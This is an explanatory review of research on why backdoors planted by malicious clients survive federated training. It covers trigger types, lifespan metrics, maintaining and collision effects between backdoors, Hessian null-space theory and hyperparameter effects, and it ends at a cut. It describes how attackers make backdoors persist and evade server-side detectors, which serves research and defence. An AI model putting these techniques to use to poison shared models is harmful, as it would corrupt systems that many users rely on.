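# Why Backdoors Survive Federated Training: Theories, Evidence and What Detectors Need

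## What does it mean for a backdoor to survive federated training?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without any of them handing over their data. Each party, such as a phone, hospital or bank, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the altered copy to a central server. The server merges the copies and sends out the result for another round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for mobile phones, whose photographs and typed messages are good training data but too private to collect.

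In federated training, the server sees neither the participants' data nor their training, so a dishonest participant can teach the shared model a hidden wrong response, called a backdoor, while the model keeps working normally for everyone else. After the attacker leaves, some backdoors disappear within a few dozen rounds of honest training, while others last for hundreds. Researchers have several partial explanations for this difference but no complete one.

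### One round of federated averaging

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together here as θ. Training lowers a loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training data. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, splits this work between participants, called clients. Round *t* runs as follows.

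1. The server picks a random subset $S_t$ of the clients and sends them the current global model $\theta^t$.
2. Each selected client *k* starts from $\theta^t$ and takes many gradient steps on its own data, $\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta \nabla F_k(\theta_k)$. Here $F_k$ is the average loss over the client's examples and η, the learning rate, sets the size of a step.
3. Each selected client returns its model $\theta_k^t$, and the server adds the weighted average of the changes to the global model:

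$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,(\theta_k^t - \theta^t)$$

Client *k* holds $n_k$ examples, and *n* is the total for the clients in that round. Some experimenters give every selected client the same weight. *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) does this, using a set-up fairly typical of the field, with 100 clients, 10 of which take part in each round.

Partial participation limits what an attacker can do. One malicious client among ten supplies a tenth of the average in a round when the server selects it, and nothing in the other rounds. Uneven data, called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), help the attacker. One client's photographs may be nearly all cats and another's nearly all trucks. McMahan and colleagues point out that a client's own loss can then be an arbitrarily bad guide to the loss over everyone's data. Honest clients' updates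 point in different directions, so a malicious update need not stand out. *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 clients with very uneven data and found that the malicious client's updates were slightly smaller than those of most honest clients.

### Backdoors, triggers and target labels

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), an early and influential study of these attacks, gives the example of a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, including "car" and "bird". An attacker collects pictures of cars with racing stripes, labels them "bird", mixes them with correctly labelled pictures and trains its local copy of the model on the mixture. If the attack works, the global model still recognises ordinary cars but classifies cars with racing stripes as birds. The stripe is the trigger and "bird" is the target label. Backdoor accuracy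 is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label.

Four types of trigger recur in the experiments, and Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanDam*, give short definitions of them all:

- **Pixel pattern:** a fixed patch that the attacker stamps onto an image.
- **Blended noise:** a random image or noise mask that the attacker mixes faintly into the whole picture.
- **Semantic:** a feature that occurs naturally in the scene, such as the racing stripe, so that nobody has to edit the image.
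- **Edge-case:** rare inputs from the tail of the data, such as the pictures of Southwest Airlines planes that Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, labelled "truck".

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are inputs unlike those of the main task, such as handwritten letters given to a classifier of photographs. Whether an input is OOD depends on what it is compared with. A photograph of a striped car is ordinary for the classifier as a whole but far outside what the label "bird" normally covers. Li and Dai use the narrower comparison when they describe every backdoor sample as OOD with respect to the benign samples of the target class.

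Batch normalisation (BN) can make a backdoor seem to have disappeared when the weights behind it are largely intact. Many image networks contain BN layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them. During training, these layers use the mean and variance of the current batch of images. At prediction time, they use running averages stored over many batches, called the BN statistics. If the training data change, these averages drift, and the network may start to respond differently to old inputs even if the weights that matter for those inputs have hardly moved. The effect can be large. In one of Li and Dai's tests, the server trained the global model briefly on handwritten characters in every round. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was about 87% when the server then restored the earlier BN statistics, and about 73% when it did not.

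Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of neural networks to lose an earlier task once they stop training on its data. A network that learns to recognise birds and then trains only on vehicles gets worse at birds, because the new loss doesn't penalise errors on them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues noted early on that a global model can forget a backdoor in a similar way, because it trains on its main task in every round but on the backdoor only in rounds when the server happens to select the attacker.

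### Measuring how long a backdoor lasts

The usual yardstick is the lifespan. Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, define it for a threshold γ, where $t_0$ is the round in which the attacker finishes poisoning and $f(\theta^t, D_{\text{test}})$ is the backdoor accuracy of the global model in round *t*:

$$L(\gamma) = \max\{\,t \mid f(\theta^t, D_{\text{test}}) > \gamma\,\} - t_0$$

This is the number of rounds from the end of the attack to the last round in which backdoor accuracy is above the threshold. Here is a made-up series for an attacker who stops in round 100.

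| Round | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 105 | 106 | 107 | 108 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor accuracy (%) | 96 | 81 | 62 | 47 | 44 | 55 | 58 | 41 | 30 |

If accuracy stays low after round 108, the last round above 50% is round 106, so the lifespan L(50%) is 6. The lifespan is 2 with a threshold of 60% and 7 with a threshold of 40%.

The series includes a dip and recovery in the middle because Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw image backdoors weaken just after insertion and then regain strength. The definitions of lifespan in use give different results on such a curve. Zhang and colleagues describe the lifespan in words as the first epoch in which accuracy drops below the threshold, which is the third after the attack in this series. Their formula instead gives the last epoch above the threshold, which is the sixth. Counting every round above 50% after the attack gives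 4.

Real experiments show larger gaps. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made a system for flagging crimes in surveillance video pass low-light incidents as normal. In the runs with intermittent poisoning and federated averaging, backdoor accuracy after the attack was at or above 50% for about 3 rounds on average, 40% for 15, 30% for 137 and 25% for 336. Yet the same runs took only 120 rounds on average to fall below 25% and remain there. A curve that settles below 25% at round 120 can't spend 336 rounds above it, so fluctuations must be handled differently in the two counts, probably by smoothing over a window of rounds.

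A low threshold may also count ordinary mistakes as survival of the backdoor. This system has only two possible answers and presumably misses some incidents without any attack, so those misses alone may reach a 25% threshold. Similarly, when a pixel-pattern attack failed completely in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, backdoor accuracy stayed at 10% because a tenth of the images were birds. A reported lifespan therefore means little without the threshold and the accuracy that a clean model would show on the same triggered inputs.

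### The early finding: backdoors fade

Bagdasaryan and colleagues began with the problem of dilution. An attacker who merely trains on mislabelled pictures sees the averaging cancel most of the work, and the global model soon loses the rest. Their remedy was to scale up the malicious update before sending it. If the attacker wants the global model to become *X*, it submits

$$\theta^t + \gamma\,(X - \theta^t)$$

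with the factor γ (a scaling factor here, not the threshold above) chosen to undo the server's averaging; in their experiments it was 100. Late in training the honest updates nearly cancel one another, so the new global model comes out close to *X*. One malicious client in one round was enough.

Backdoor accuracy jumped to almost 100% at once and then gradually declined over the next 95 rounds, while accuracy on the main task did not change. A backdoor triggered by striped walls behind cars kept its accuracy better than one triggered by green cars. In a next-word prediction model, even a fairly poor backdoor remained effective for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors that the attacker inserted in the very early rounds of training disappeared quickly, while those inserted when the model had nearly converged tended to last a long time.

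Zhang and colleagues later considered it well established that backdoors are temporary. In their word-prediction test, a standard backdoor fell below 50% in 11 rounds and to zero in 24. Dai and Li said that forgetting will eventually erase any backdoor, however strong the attacker, but conceded that the reason for the rapid fading was "still not fully understood".

The claim that backdoors fade once the attacker stops now looks too strong as a general rule, at least on the timescale of an experiment. The attack in *SPA* (2025) kept backdoor accuracy above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attacker stopped, on a system with no defence. The experiment ended while the backdoor was still working, so it might still have been erased eventually. But the result shows that whether a backdoor fades within a few dozen rounds depends on the attack and the training conditions, and a theory has to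 account for both outcomes.

### Three kinds of survival

"The backdoor persists" can mean three different things, and papers often run them together.

A backdoor survives benign rounds if it persists after the attacker has left and only honest clients are training the model. Lifespan measures this kind of survival, and the results of the early single-round attacks concern it too.

When the attacker keeps taking part in training, honest participants' updates erode the backdoor and the attacker repairs it. Whether the backdoor survives therefore depends on how often the attacker participates and how fast the backdoor fades. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker controlling fewer than 1% of the participants could stop the model from unlearning the backdoor.

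Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, offer a simple calculation that separates erosion from repair. Their trainers take turns, one per step, instead of working in parallel as in federated averaging. Each step falls to a malicious trainer with probability *p* and to an honest one with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. Suppose that a working backdoor withstands π honest steps in a row and drops below the threshold at the next one, and that a single malicious step restores it fully. The expected number of steps before it drops is then

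$$\frac{1 - q^{\pi+1}}{p\,q^{\pi+1}}$$

Let π be 5. With no attackers left, the backdoor drops at the sixth step. If a tenth of the steps are malicious, it takes 8.8 steps on average to drop, and if half are, it takes 126. These figures depend on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that a single malicious step fully restores the backdoor. Even without that assumption, a backdoor that honest training would erase quickly can last a long time if someone keeps renewing it.

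Li and Dai evaluate their detector by reporting the model's backdoor accuracy when the attacker stops, usually after 250 rounds of continuous poisoning, so their results do not measure how long the backdoor would have lasted afterwards. Dai and colleagues later ran the same detector against an attacker who poisoned throughout training, and backdoor accuracy rose to 40% before detection became reliable.

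A backdoor's survival can also depend on whether the model is later trained on another backdoor, with new mislabelled inputs, a different trigger and none of the original triggered inputs. Li and Dai observed that a new backdoor with the same target label can preserve the old one, which would otherwise have faded quickly. They call this the maintaining effect and use it in their detector, where the server plants a harmless task of its own and checks which clients' training preserves it. They warned that the effect might not hold for every pair of backdoors. Li and colleagues reported an opposite effect, the collision effect, in which a later, distinct backdoor suppresses the earlier one.

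Lifespans cannot settle this question because they measure how correctly labelled data affect a backdoor, whereas maintenance and collision depend on how a second set of wrong labels affects it. Li and Dai had shown the maintaining effect only by experiment. They called for a theoretical explanation, which they hoped would guide the design of stronger detectors.

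## When does one planted backdoor keep another alive?

The experiment behind the maintaining effect was small and involved no federated learning. Li and Dai trained one ResNet18 image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave the attacker full access to the training. The attacker first mixed pictures of cars in front of vertically striped walls into the training data, all labelled with its target class. From a chosen iteration onwards, it replaced these pictures with images stamped with a pixel pattern and given the same label. In a comparison run, the attacker stopped poisoning at that iteration and ordinary training continued.

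After the switch, neither run included poisoned striped-wall pictures, so any difference between the runs should come from the pixel pattern. In the first measurements, accuracy on the striped-wall backdoor gradually fell to zero once the attacker stopped planting it, and the pixel pattern did little to slow the fall.

### How batch normalisation hid the effect

Li and Dai traced this result to drift in the stored BN statistics. With a stored mean μ and standard deviation σ, a BN layer turns each incoming value *a* into the following, before a learned scale and shift:

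$$\hat{a} = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose one feature inside the network has the value 5 on pictures with striped walls, and the next layer counts any rescaled value above 2 as evidence for the target label. With a stored mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the rescaled value is 3 and the backdoor works. If the stored mean then drifts to 3 and the standard deviation to 2, the same picture produces a rescaled value of 1 and the backdoor fails, although no weight has changed.

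Li and Dai therefore saved the running mean and variance from the iteration just before the switch and restored them whenever they tested the striped-wall backdoor, leaving the training itself unchanged. With the old statistics restored, the backdoor kept much more of its accuracy when the pixel pattern followed it than when only ordinary training did, in which case it faded quickly. Both runs received the same correction, so the correction alone can't account for the difference. Ordinary training had erased the backdoor from the weights, and training on the pixel pattern had largely prevented this.

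An attacker would not get the corrected accuracy from the finished model, because that model uses its current statistics. In the first measurements, which used those statistics, the striped-wall backdoor was almost as ineffective with the pixel pattern as without it. The maintaining effect is therefore on what remains in the weights, and a theory has to distinguish that from how the model behaves in use. The distinction is less of an obstacle for a detector, since a server that inspects its clients' models can choose which statistics to use.

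### The explanation in words

Li and Dai explain the effect in terms of mappings from inputs to labels. Ordinary training maps typical members of a class, such as normal birds, to the label "bird". A backdoor also maps inputs that are out-of-distribution (OOD) for that class to the same label. When the attacker stops, the training data contain examples of the ordinary mapping only, and the OOD mapping gradually weakens. A new backdoor with the same target label supplies fresh examples of the OOD mapping. On this account, the two triggers need not look alike, as long as both differ from ordinary members of the class.

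The account is plausible but imprecise. It does not specify how similar two sets of OOD inputs must be for one backdoor to preserve the other, or predict how much accuracy the older backdoor should keep. These gaps support Li and Dai's warning about other pairs of backdoors and their request for a theory.

The pixel-pattern backdoor might also have created part of the striped-wall accuracy rather than preserved it. In *Coward*, Li and colleagues examined a malicious client's model in a system where the server had planted nothing. The client had trained on a backdoor with target class 0, and its model also classified handwritten characters as class 0 at a high rate. Since there was no earlier task to maintain, the backdoor had apparently spread to unusual inputs in general. Running Li and Dai's experiment with the pixel pattern but no striped-wall stage would show how much of the accuracy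 arose this way.

Some evidence that a new backdoor really preserves an existing one comes from an attack Li and Dai simulated on their own detector. The attacker first trained on correctly labelled data to erase the server's planted task (the indicator task), then planted its backdoor. The detector caught about half of the malicious updates, against more than nine in ten in comparable runs without the first step. If a new backdoor could create the indicator accuracy from nothing, erasing the task beforehand should have made little difference. But the detector still caught half, so either the erasure was incomplete or the new backdoor created some of the accuracy.

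Li and Dai also report that the indicator task fades faster when the attacker uses a higher learning rate, and that the maintaining effect is weaker when the main task has more classes.

The server's own indicator task may also help keep an attacker's backdoor alive. When Li and colleagues tested Li and Dai's detector with attackers making up 70% of the clients, some malicious updates got through and the attackers' backdoor grew stronger. Li and colleagues suggest that the indicator task then helped to maintain it. They did not isolate this effect, but it would be expected if any task with the right label can maintain any other.

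### When the target labels differ

The collision experiment in *Coward* follows the same plan with different labels. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and first planted a backdoor with target class 1, using a WaNet trigger, which warps the whole image slightly and is hard to see. They then planted a pixel-pattern backdoor with target class 0. They restored the earlier BN statistics for the test, as Li and Dai had done.

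Accuracy on the WaNet backdoor fell steadily as the model learned the pixel-pattern backdoor. It fell clearly less in the control run, where training only continued on correctly labelled data. Since backdoors tend to fade anyway, only the loss beyond that in the control run counts as collision.

Taken together with the maintaining effect, the result suggests a simple rule. Backdoors with the same target label tend to coexist, and backdoors with different target labels tend to interfere. Sorting the possible cases by trigger and label gives this table:

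| | Same target label | Different target label |
|---|---|---|
| **Same trigger** | The second stage just repeats the first | The same inputs get a new label, so the old response has to go |
| **Different trigger** | Maintenance (striped walls, then pixel pattern) | Collision (WaNet, then pixel pattern) |

The outcomes in the upper row follow almost directly from the definitions. The lower row is harder to explain, because the network's response to the old trigger changes with the label it learns for another trigger, even though the old trigger never appears during the second stage.

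Li and colleagues extend Li and Dai's explanation to cover why a new backdoor can either preserve or weaken an older one. They propose that different triggers fall into a shared out-of-distribution region of the network's internal representation. A new trigger with the old label reinforces the mapping from that region to the label, while one with a different label redirects the region and weakens the older backdoor.

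The two experiments differ in the first trigger as well as in the labels, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the labels. The cleanest test would keep both triggers and change only one label. Still, collision does not seem to depend on one particular pair of triggers. Li and colleagues built a detector that relies on collision. The server plants a backdoor-like task, called a watermark, with target label 8, while the attacker's target label is 0. They tested six watermark triggers against three kinds of attack trigger. In all eighteen combinations, the attacker's training pushed watermark accuracy below 5% in at least 96% of the malicious updates.

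They also varied the watermark's label from 1 to 9, and detection worked each time. This range leaves out label 0, where the watermark and the attack would have the same label. If the rule is right, the attack should preserve the watermark in that case and the detector should fail, so trying label 0 would be a useful test of the theory.

### Ten triggers in one network

*Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024), a broader study of interacting triggers, helps to clarify what kind of conflict collision is. Li, He and colleagues planted ten triggers at once in the same CIFAR-10 classifier, each on a separate 1% of the training images, and averaged the results over four network designs. Mean backdoor accuracy was 98.5% when all ten triggers had one target label, 88.0% when each image's target was the class after its true one, and 86.4% when the targets were random, so that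 the triggers had none in common.

A network can therefore hold many backdoors with different target labels at once. Collision depends on the order of training, because the old backdoor's images are absent while the network trains on the new one's. It can't be due to a lack of room or to any general incompatibility between such backdoors. The result is also too complex to explain by placing all triggers in a single OOD region with a single label. Li, He and colleagues also plotted the networks' internal representations of triggered images. In the runs with a common target and with random targets, they found distinct clusters, which they offer as the reason the triggers can coexist.

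Two triggers did much worse than the others when the targets were random: BadNets, a small checkerboard patch, reached 52%, and Adv, an altered version of the same checkerboard, reached 42%. With a common target label, both reached almost 100%. The most likely reason is that the network could not easily tell the two apart, which does damage only when their targets differ. If so, the strength of the interaction depends on how similar the triggers look to the network, and whether it helps or hurts the backdoors depends on the labels.

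Results with very few poisoned images support the same conclusion. On a ResNet-18, BadNets worked on only 1% of test images when the training data contained ten poisoned images and no other trigger. It worked on 99% when the data also contained nine other triggers with the same target label and ten images each. Adv rose from 1% to 93%, and Dynamic, a trigger that generates a separate pattern for each image, rose from 19% to 89%. Three triggers that alter the whole image in other ways (Smooth, Nash and WaNet) stayed below 10% in both settings, so a common label was evidently not enough to help them. These figures suggest that images poisoned with one trigger also help the network learn similar triggers, but they come from one network design. On the other three designs, BadNets worked on between 0.5% and 46% of test images in the same ten-trigger test.

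Li, He and colleagues then planted the triggers one after another, changing to a new one every ten epochs (passes through the training data). Most earlier backdoors lost accuracy, which they call overwriting. OnePixel, which alters a single pixel, dropped from 92% to 41% after training on BadNets, and to 2% after training on Trojan, another small patch. The implications for the maintaining effect depend on the triggers' target labels, which are not specified in the discussion of the sequential results. If the targets differed, overwriting is the same thing as collision, but if the triggers shared a target, the result is a counterexample to the idea that any backdoor maintains any other with the same label. Ordinary forgetting and drifting BN statistics could also account for part of the loss.

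Some backdoors recovered when the model was later trained on a different trigger. BadNets, for example, had fallen to 45% before training on Dynamic returned it to 100%. Li, He and colleagues tentatively propose three mechanisms for how triggers interact. The first could explain this recovery: traces of a suppressed trigger may stay in the weights and re-emerge when a related pattern reinforces them. Triggers may also share internal features, so that training on one changes the response to another, and conspicuous triggers may dominate training and overwrite faint ones.

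Shared features may be enough to explain the recoveries. After training on Trojan, the network responded to the Dynamic trigger 94% of the time, and judging by the order of the reported results, it had not yet trained on Dynamic. If so, there was no trace of Dynamic to revive. Here too, training a network on the later backdoor alone and then testing the earlier trigger would show whether a recovery depends on a retained trace or only on shared features. Li, He and colleagues present all three mechanisms as preliminary and call for a rigorous analysis.

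### Forgetting one planted task and keeping another

The two detectors depend on honest training having opposite effects. Li and Dai's detector flags clients that preserve the indicator task, so honest training must erase it, whereas *Coward* flags clients that destroy the watermark, so honest training must leave it in place. Yet in both cases the server trains the global model on OOD images just before sending it out, and honest clients then train on ordinary photographs. A theory of planted tasks has to explain how both detectors can work.

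The tasks themselves differ in several ways:

| | Indicator task | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted images** | 800 OOD images | 1,000 OOD images, plus copies of a fifth of them with a trigger |
| **Labels** | A random main-task label for each image | A fixed label for each OOD class, and one label for all triggered copies |
| **What the server measures** | Accuracy on the images with each label, of which it takes the highest | Share of triggered copies that still get the watermark label |
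| **Result for an honest client** | Below 95% | Above 5% |

The behaviour of malicious clients is easier to explain, and the same rule about labels covers both detectors. Random labelling spreads the 800 indicator images over all ten classes, so about 80 of them have the attacker's target label, whichever it is. The maintaining effect should protect those 80, and the server checks only the label with the highest accuracy. The watermark has a single label, which will usually differ from the attacker's, so the collision effect should destroy it.

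For honest clients, the contradiction comes partly from the different thresholds, and the words "forget" and "retain" exaggerate it. A planted task that still had 50% accuracy after local training would count as forgotten under the 95% threshold and as retained under the 5% threshold. In the *Coward* experiments with 10 of 100 clients taking part in each round, most honest clients left watermark accuracy above 50%, though it varied widely.

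The indicator task is still likely to be more fragile than the watermark. In the indicator task, two handwritten copies of the letter *a* may be labeled "cat" and "truck". No general feature of the images predicts such labels, so the network has to memorize each image's peculiarities, and small changes to its features could easily undo that. For the watermark, the network learns one rule that holds for every triggered image. The amount of training can't explain the difference, because the server trains the watermark for only five iterations at a low learning rate and the indicator task for 200 by default.

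Li and colleagues partly credit the fixed labels. They think a stable correspondence between OOD classes and main-task classes ties the OOD images to features the main task already uses, which helps the watermark carry over to ordinary images and survive honest training. The particular correspondence is unimportant, since three other fixed assignments worked about equally well.

Their case studies suggest that the trigger matters more. In one honest client's model, training had destroyed the fixed class-by-class assignment, and nearly all the untriggered OOD images went to two classes. The same model still gave most of the triggered copies the watermark label. This is a single chosen case, and a proper test would also combine a trigger with random labels.

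But a trigger can't fully explain why the watermark survives, because ordinary backdoors have triggers too and honest training often erases them. The watermark is easier to preserve because it only has to last through one client's local training (two passes through that client's data) before the server inspects it. The server then plants it again in the next round, whereas the striped-wall backdoor was not replanted.

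In a simplified test, ten clients took part in every round, and one began its attack in round 21. Its watermark accuracy dropped almost to zero, while the nine honest clients kept theirs high. This difference depended on the BN correction, which restores the BN statistics from the planting stage. Without it, even honest clients could not hold the watermark steadily. A theory that predicts changes in the weights should therefore be compared with the corrected figures. To predict the uncorrected ones, it would also have to account for BN drift.

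Honest clients also differ considerably in how much of the watermark survives their training. When Li and colleagues set the watermark threshold at 1%, about 1% of honest updates fell below it; at 20%, about 14% did. The researchers attribute this mainly to clients with very unbalanced data, whose training can erase a watermark that other honest clients leave largely intact.

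## Why does ordinary training erase some backdoors and leave others?

Honest clients have no triggered inputs in their data, so their training loss doesn't directly penalize the backdoor. The backdoor fades only because some of the parameter changes that improve the main task also happen to undo the attacker's changes. How quickly it fades depends on how sharply the honest clients' loss curves in the direction the attacker moved the model.

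### Steep and flat directions

The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each parameter. The Hessian, written *H*, is the matrix of second derivatives, and it gives the change in the gradient when the parameters move. For a small move δ,

$$\nabla F(\theta + \delta) \approx \nabla F(\theta) + H\delta$$

A model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, and the loss $F = a^2/2$ has the gradient (*a*, 0). The curvature is 1 along *a* and 0 along *b*, because changing *b* affects neither the loss nor the gradient. The null space of the Hessian *H* is the set of directions that *H* sends to zero, which here is the *b* axis.

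Suppose an attacker raises both parameters by 1, and honest training follows with a learning rate of 0.05. Each step subtracts 0.05*a* from *a*, so the attacker's change to *a* shrinks by 5% per step. The change to *b* stays at 1 because the gradient along *b* is always zero. Large neural networks usually have many nearly flat directions, so an attacker has many directions in which to make a lasting change.

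### From one round to the next

In *FL-WBC*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) extended this reasoning to federated averaging. They compared two imaginary runs of the same training, with malicious clients that attack in a certain round of one run but behave honestly in that round of the other. From then on, both runs select the same honest clients, who train on the same batches of data. Let θ be the parameters with the attack, $\tilde\theta$ the parameters without it, and δ = θ − $\tilde\theta$.

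For client *k*, subtracting one run's local gradient step from the other's gives

$$\delta_{i+1} = \delta_i - \eta\,[\nabla F_k(\theta_i) - \nabla F_k(\tilde\theta_i)] \approx (I - \eta H_{k,i})\,\delta_i$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and $H_{k,i}$ is the Hessian of the client's loss at step *i*. The approximation replaces the difference between the two gradients with *H*δ. After *m* local steps, the client has multiplied δ by *m* such matrices. The server then averages the clients' models with weights $w_k$ that sum to one:

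$$\delta^{t} \approx \Big[\sum_{k \in S_t} w_k \prod_{i=0}^{m-1} (I - \eta H_{k,i})\Big]\,\delta^{t-1}$$

If δ lies in the null space of every participating client's Hessian, then *H*δ = 0 at every step, so each client returns δ unchanged and averaging preserves it. Under this approximation, honest training never removes the attacker's change.

The derivation assumes a small δ, which is doubtful for an attack that replaces almost the whole global model in one round, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues' did. Curvature in a neural network can also be negative, in which case δ grows. The recursion describes parameters, whereas a backdoor's lifespan depends on its accuracy. To connect the two, Sun and colleagues assume that the attack's success depends mainly on δ and little on how the rest of the model develops. The recursion also leaves out the stored BN statistics, which gradient steps do not update.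 The small networks in Sun and colleagues' experiments had no BN layers.

### Half-lives

For a δ that lies along one direction of constant curvature *h*, the matrices reduce to numbers. Each local step multiplies δ by 1 − η*h*, and a round of *m* steps multiplies it by $(1 - \eta h)^m$. The half-life in rounds is

$$\frac{\ln 2}{-m \ln(1 - \eta h)}$$

With a learning rate of 0.05 and two local steps per round, the results are as follows.

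| Curvature along δ | Share of δ left after one round | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every client | 0.9025 | about 7 rounds |
| 0.1 for every client | 0.9900 | about 69 rounds |
| 1 for a tenth of the clients, 0 for the rest | 0.9903 | about 71 rounds |

The last row averages over random client selection: 0.1 × 0.9025 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9903. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients, it picks none of the ten that affect δ in about a third of the rounds, and δ does not change in those rounds.

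A backdoor can therefore last ten times as long if it changes the model in a direction that only a few clients' data constrain. Uneven data make this more likely. Sun and colleagues argue that a client holding only a few classes trains only part of the network, which gives its Hessian a larger null space. They give this as the reason attacks were harder to remove in their experiments with uneven data.

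However, larger null spaces alone do not slow the decay much. The average curvature along δ has to fall too. The last two rows of the table have nearly the same half-life because the average curvature over clients is 0.1 in both. If uneven data only concentrated the curvature, giving a tenth of the clients a curvature of 10 and the rest 0, the average would still be 1 and the half-life would rise only from 7 rounds to about 9. Sun and colleagues measured *H*δ only with evenly distributed data, so their results do not show whether uneven data lowers the average curvature.

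### The check on Fashion-MNIST

To test the null-space explanation, Sun and colleagues trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, with 100 clients, five of them malicious. The five malicious clients and five honest ones took part in each of ten attack rounds. The malicious clients trained twice, once with the attack and once without, and δ was the difference between the two resulting global models. The researchers then averaged *H*δ over the honest training in the next round.

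The result was 3.56 for the first attack, in round 5, and honest training quickly removed that attack's effect. For the nine later attacks, the result was between 0.00 and 0.07, and each effect lasted until the next attack. This fits Bagdasaryan and colleagues' finding that backdoors inserted very early disappear quickly. But Sun and colleagues did not divide by the length of δ, so a value near zero could mean either that δ lay in a flat direction or that δ was short.

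The researchers got better evidence by adding a penalty to the malicious clients' loss that pushed *H*δ towards zero. The value fell from 3.56 to 1.06 in round 5, from 0.05 to 0.00 in round 60 and from 0.07 to 0.00 in round 67. The attacks in all three rounds lasted longer. If the penalty had reduced these values only by shortening δ, it should have weakened the attacks.

The defence built on this analysis also supports it. Honest clients add random noise during local training, but only to parameters for which the loss seems nearly flat, judging by how little the gradient changed between successive steps. This removed the attack within one round on evenly distributed data and within five on uneven data, while lowering accuracy by less than 5%. Adding noise to all parameters, with the same drop in accuracy, took more than five rounds on even data and more than ten on uneven data.

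Sun and colleagues run their defence on the clients because the clients' Hessians determine how δ decays, and the server has no access to these Hessians, which depend on private data. They conclude that methods which only filter or average updates cannot efficiently repair a model once an attack has affected it.

The attackers in these experiments made the model misclassify one particular image, or ten, with no trigger, so none of the experiments tested a backdoor. Sun and colleagues argue that their derivation covers backdoors because it makes no assumption about the attacker's objective. Their argument holds for the recursion, but a backdoor may not fit into a flat direction as easily as a single memorised image does. When the server combined updates by a median or trimmed mean, the effect of a one-image attack lasted more than ten rounds, while the effect of a ten-image attack mostly ended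 within five to nine. The researchers' explanation is that more images need a larger part of parameter space. A backdoor has to work on every image with the trigger, so it may need an even larger part.

Flatness may also help an attacker insert the backdoor. According to *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (2022), a malicious update can more easily dominate the average where the honest clients' loss is flat, meaning its gradients are small.

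### What happens when honest clients train harder

We can test the recursion without computing the Hessian. When decay is slow, the half-life is roughly ln 2 / (*m*η*h*), so a tenfold increase in the learning rate η or the number of local steps *m* should cut it by about 90%.

In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) measured how such settings affect real backdoors, though they were not testing this recursion. They trained a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 10 of which took part in each round. A tenth of all clients were malicious and attacked for 200 rounds. Training then continued for 4,000 more rounds. The table gives their results for four attacks next to the rough predictions.

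| Change to honest clients' training | Predicted cut in lifespan | Measured cut in 50% lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 90% | 87–100% |
| Passes through local data from 2 to 20 | 90% | over 91% |
| Batch size from 128 to 32, giving four times as many steps | 75% | over 70% |
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 | up to 90% | 62–100% |

Weight decay, a common setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero, adds a constant λ to the curvature in all directions. A change in an otherwise flat direction therefore shrinks slowly, and is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate. Even with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, a step removes only one ten-thousandth of the change. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, can speed this up as much as tenfold. The total effect can still be large over thousands of rounds.

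The agreement is closer than one would expect from such a simple model. Honest clients also used the new settings during the attack, so some backdoors were weaker from the start, and a weaker backdoor falls below 50% accuracy sooner. This problem least affects the results for A3FL, an attack that adapts its trigger to the expected movement of the global model. Higher weight decay lowered A3FL's backdoor accuracy during the attack by less than 2 percentage points but cut its lifespan by 96%, so the shorter lifespan must come almost entirely from what happened after the attack.

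Published lifespans are also hard to compare because evaluations use different learning rates. In A3FL's original evaluation, the honest clients' learning rate fell to 0.002 when the attack began, while the evaluation of another attack, FCBA, kept it at 0.1. According to the recursion, the same δ would last about fifty times as many rounds at 0.002 as at 0.1. When Lachnit and Karame reran A3FL with a constant rate of 0.02, its 50% lifespan fell by as much as 79%.

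### The curvature of the backdoor's own loss

How far honest training moves the parameters is only part of the matter. The same movement can ruin one backdoor and barely affect another. For a movement Δ, the loss on triggered inputs, $L_b$, changes by approximately

$$\nabla L_b \cdot \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H_b\,\Delta$$

where $H_b$ is the Hessian of that loss. If the attacker has trained the backdoor well, the first term is small, and the curvature of the backdoor loss determines how much damage a given movement does. An attacker therefore benefits from flatness in both losses. A flat honest loss keeps δ in place, and a flat backdoor loss makes the backdoor tolerate movement in the other parameters.

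Zhang and colleagues applied this idea by measuring the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its curvatures) and its largest eigenvalue on the poisoned data just after an attack. They treated low values as a sign that the backdoor would withstand retraining. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which concerns models that match images with text, uses the curvature of the backdoor loss to derive an upper bound on how much clean fine-tuning can harm a backdoor. The bound implies that fine-tuning at a low learning rate does not weaken the backdoor, as long as the gradients of the clean and backdoor losses point in similar directions. The result depends mostly on this condition, because a step that lowers the clean loss then lowers the backdoor loss as well.

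### A guarantee that the effect fades

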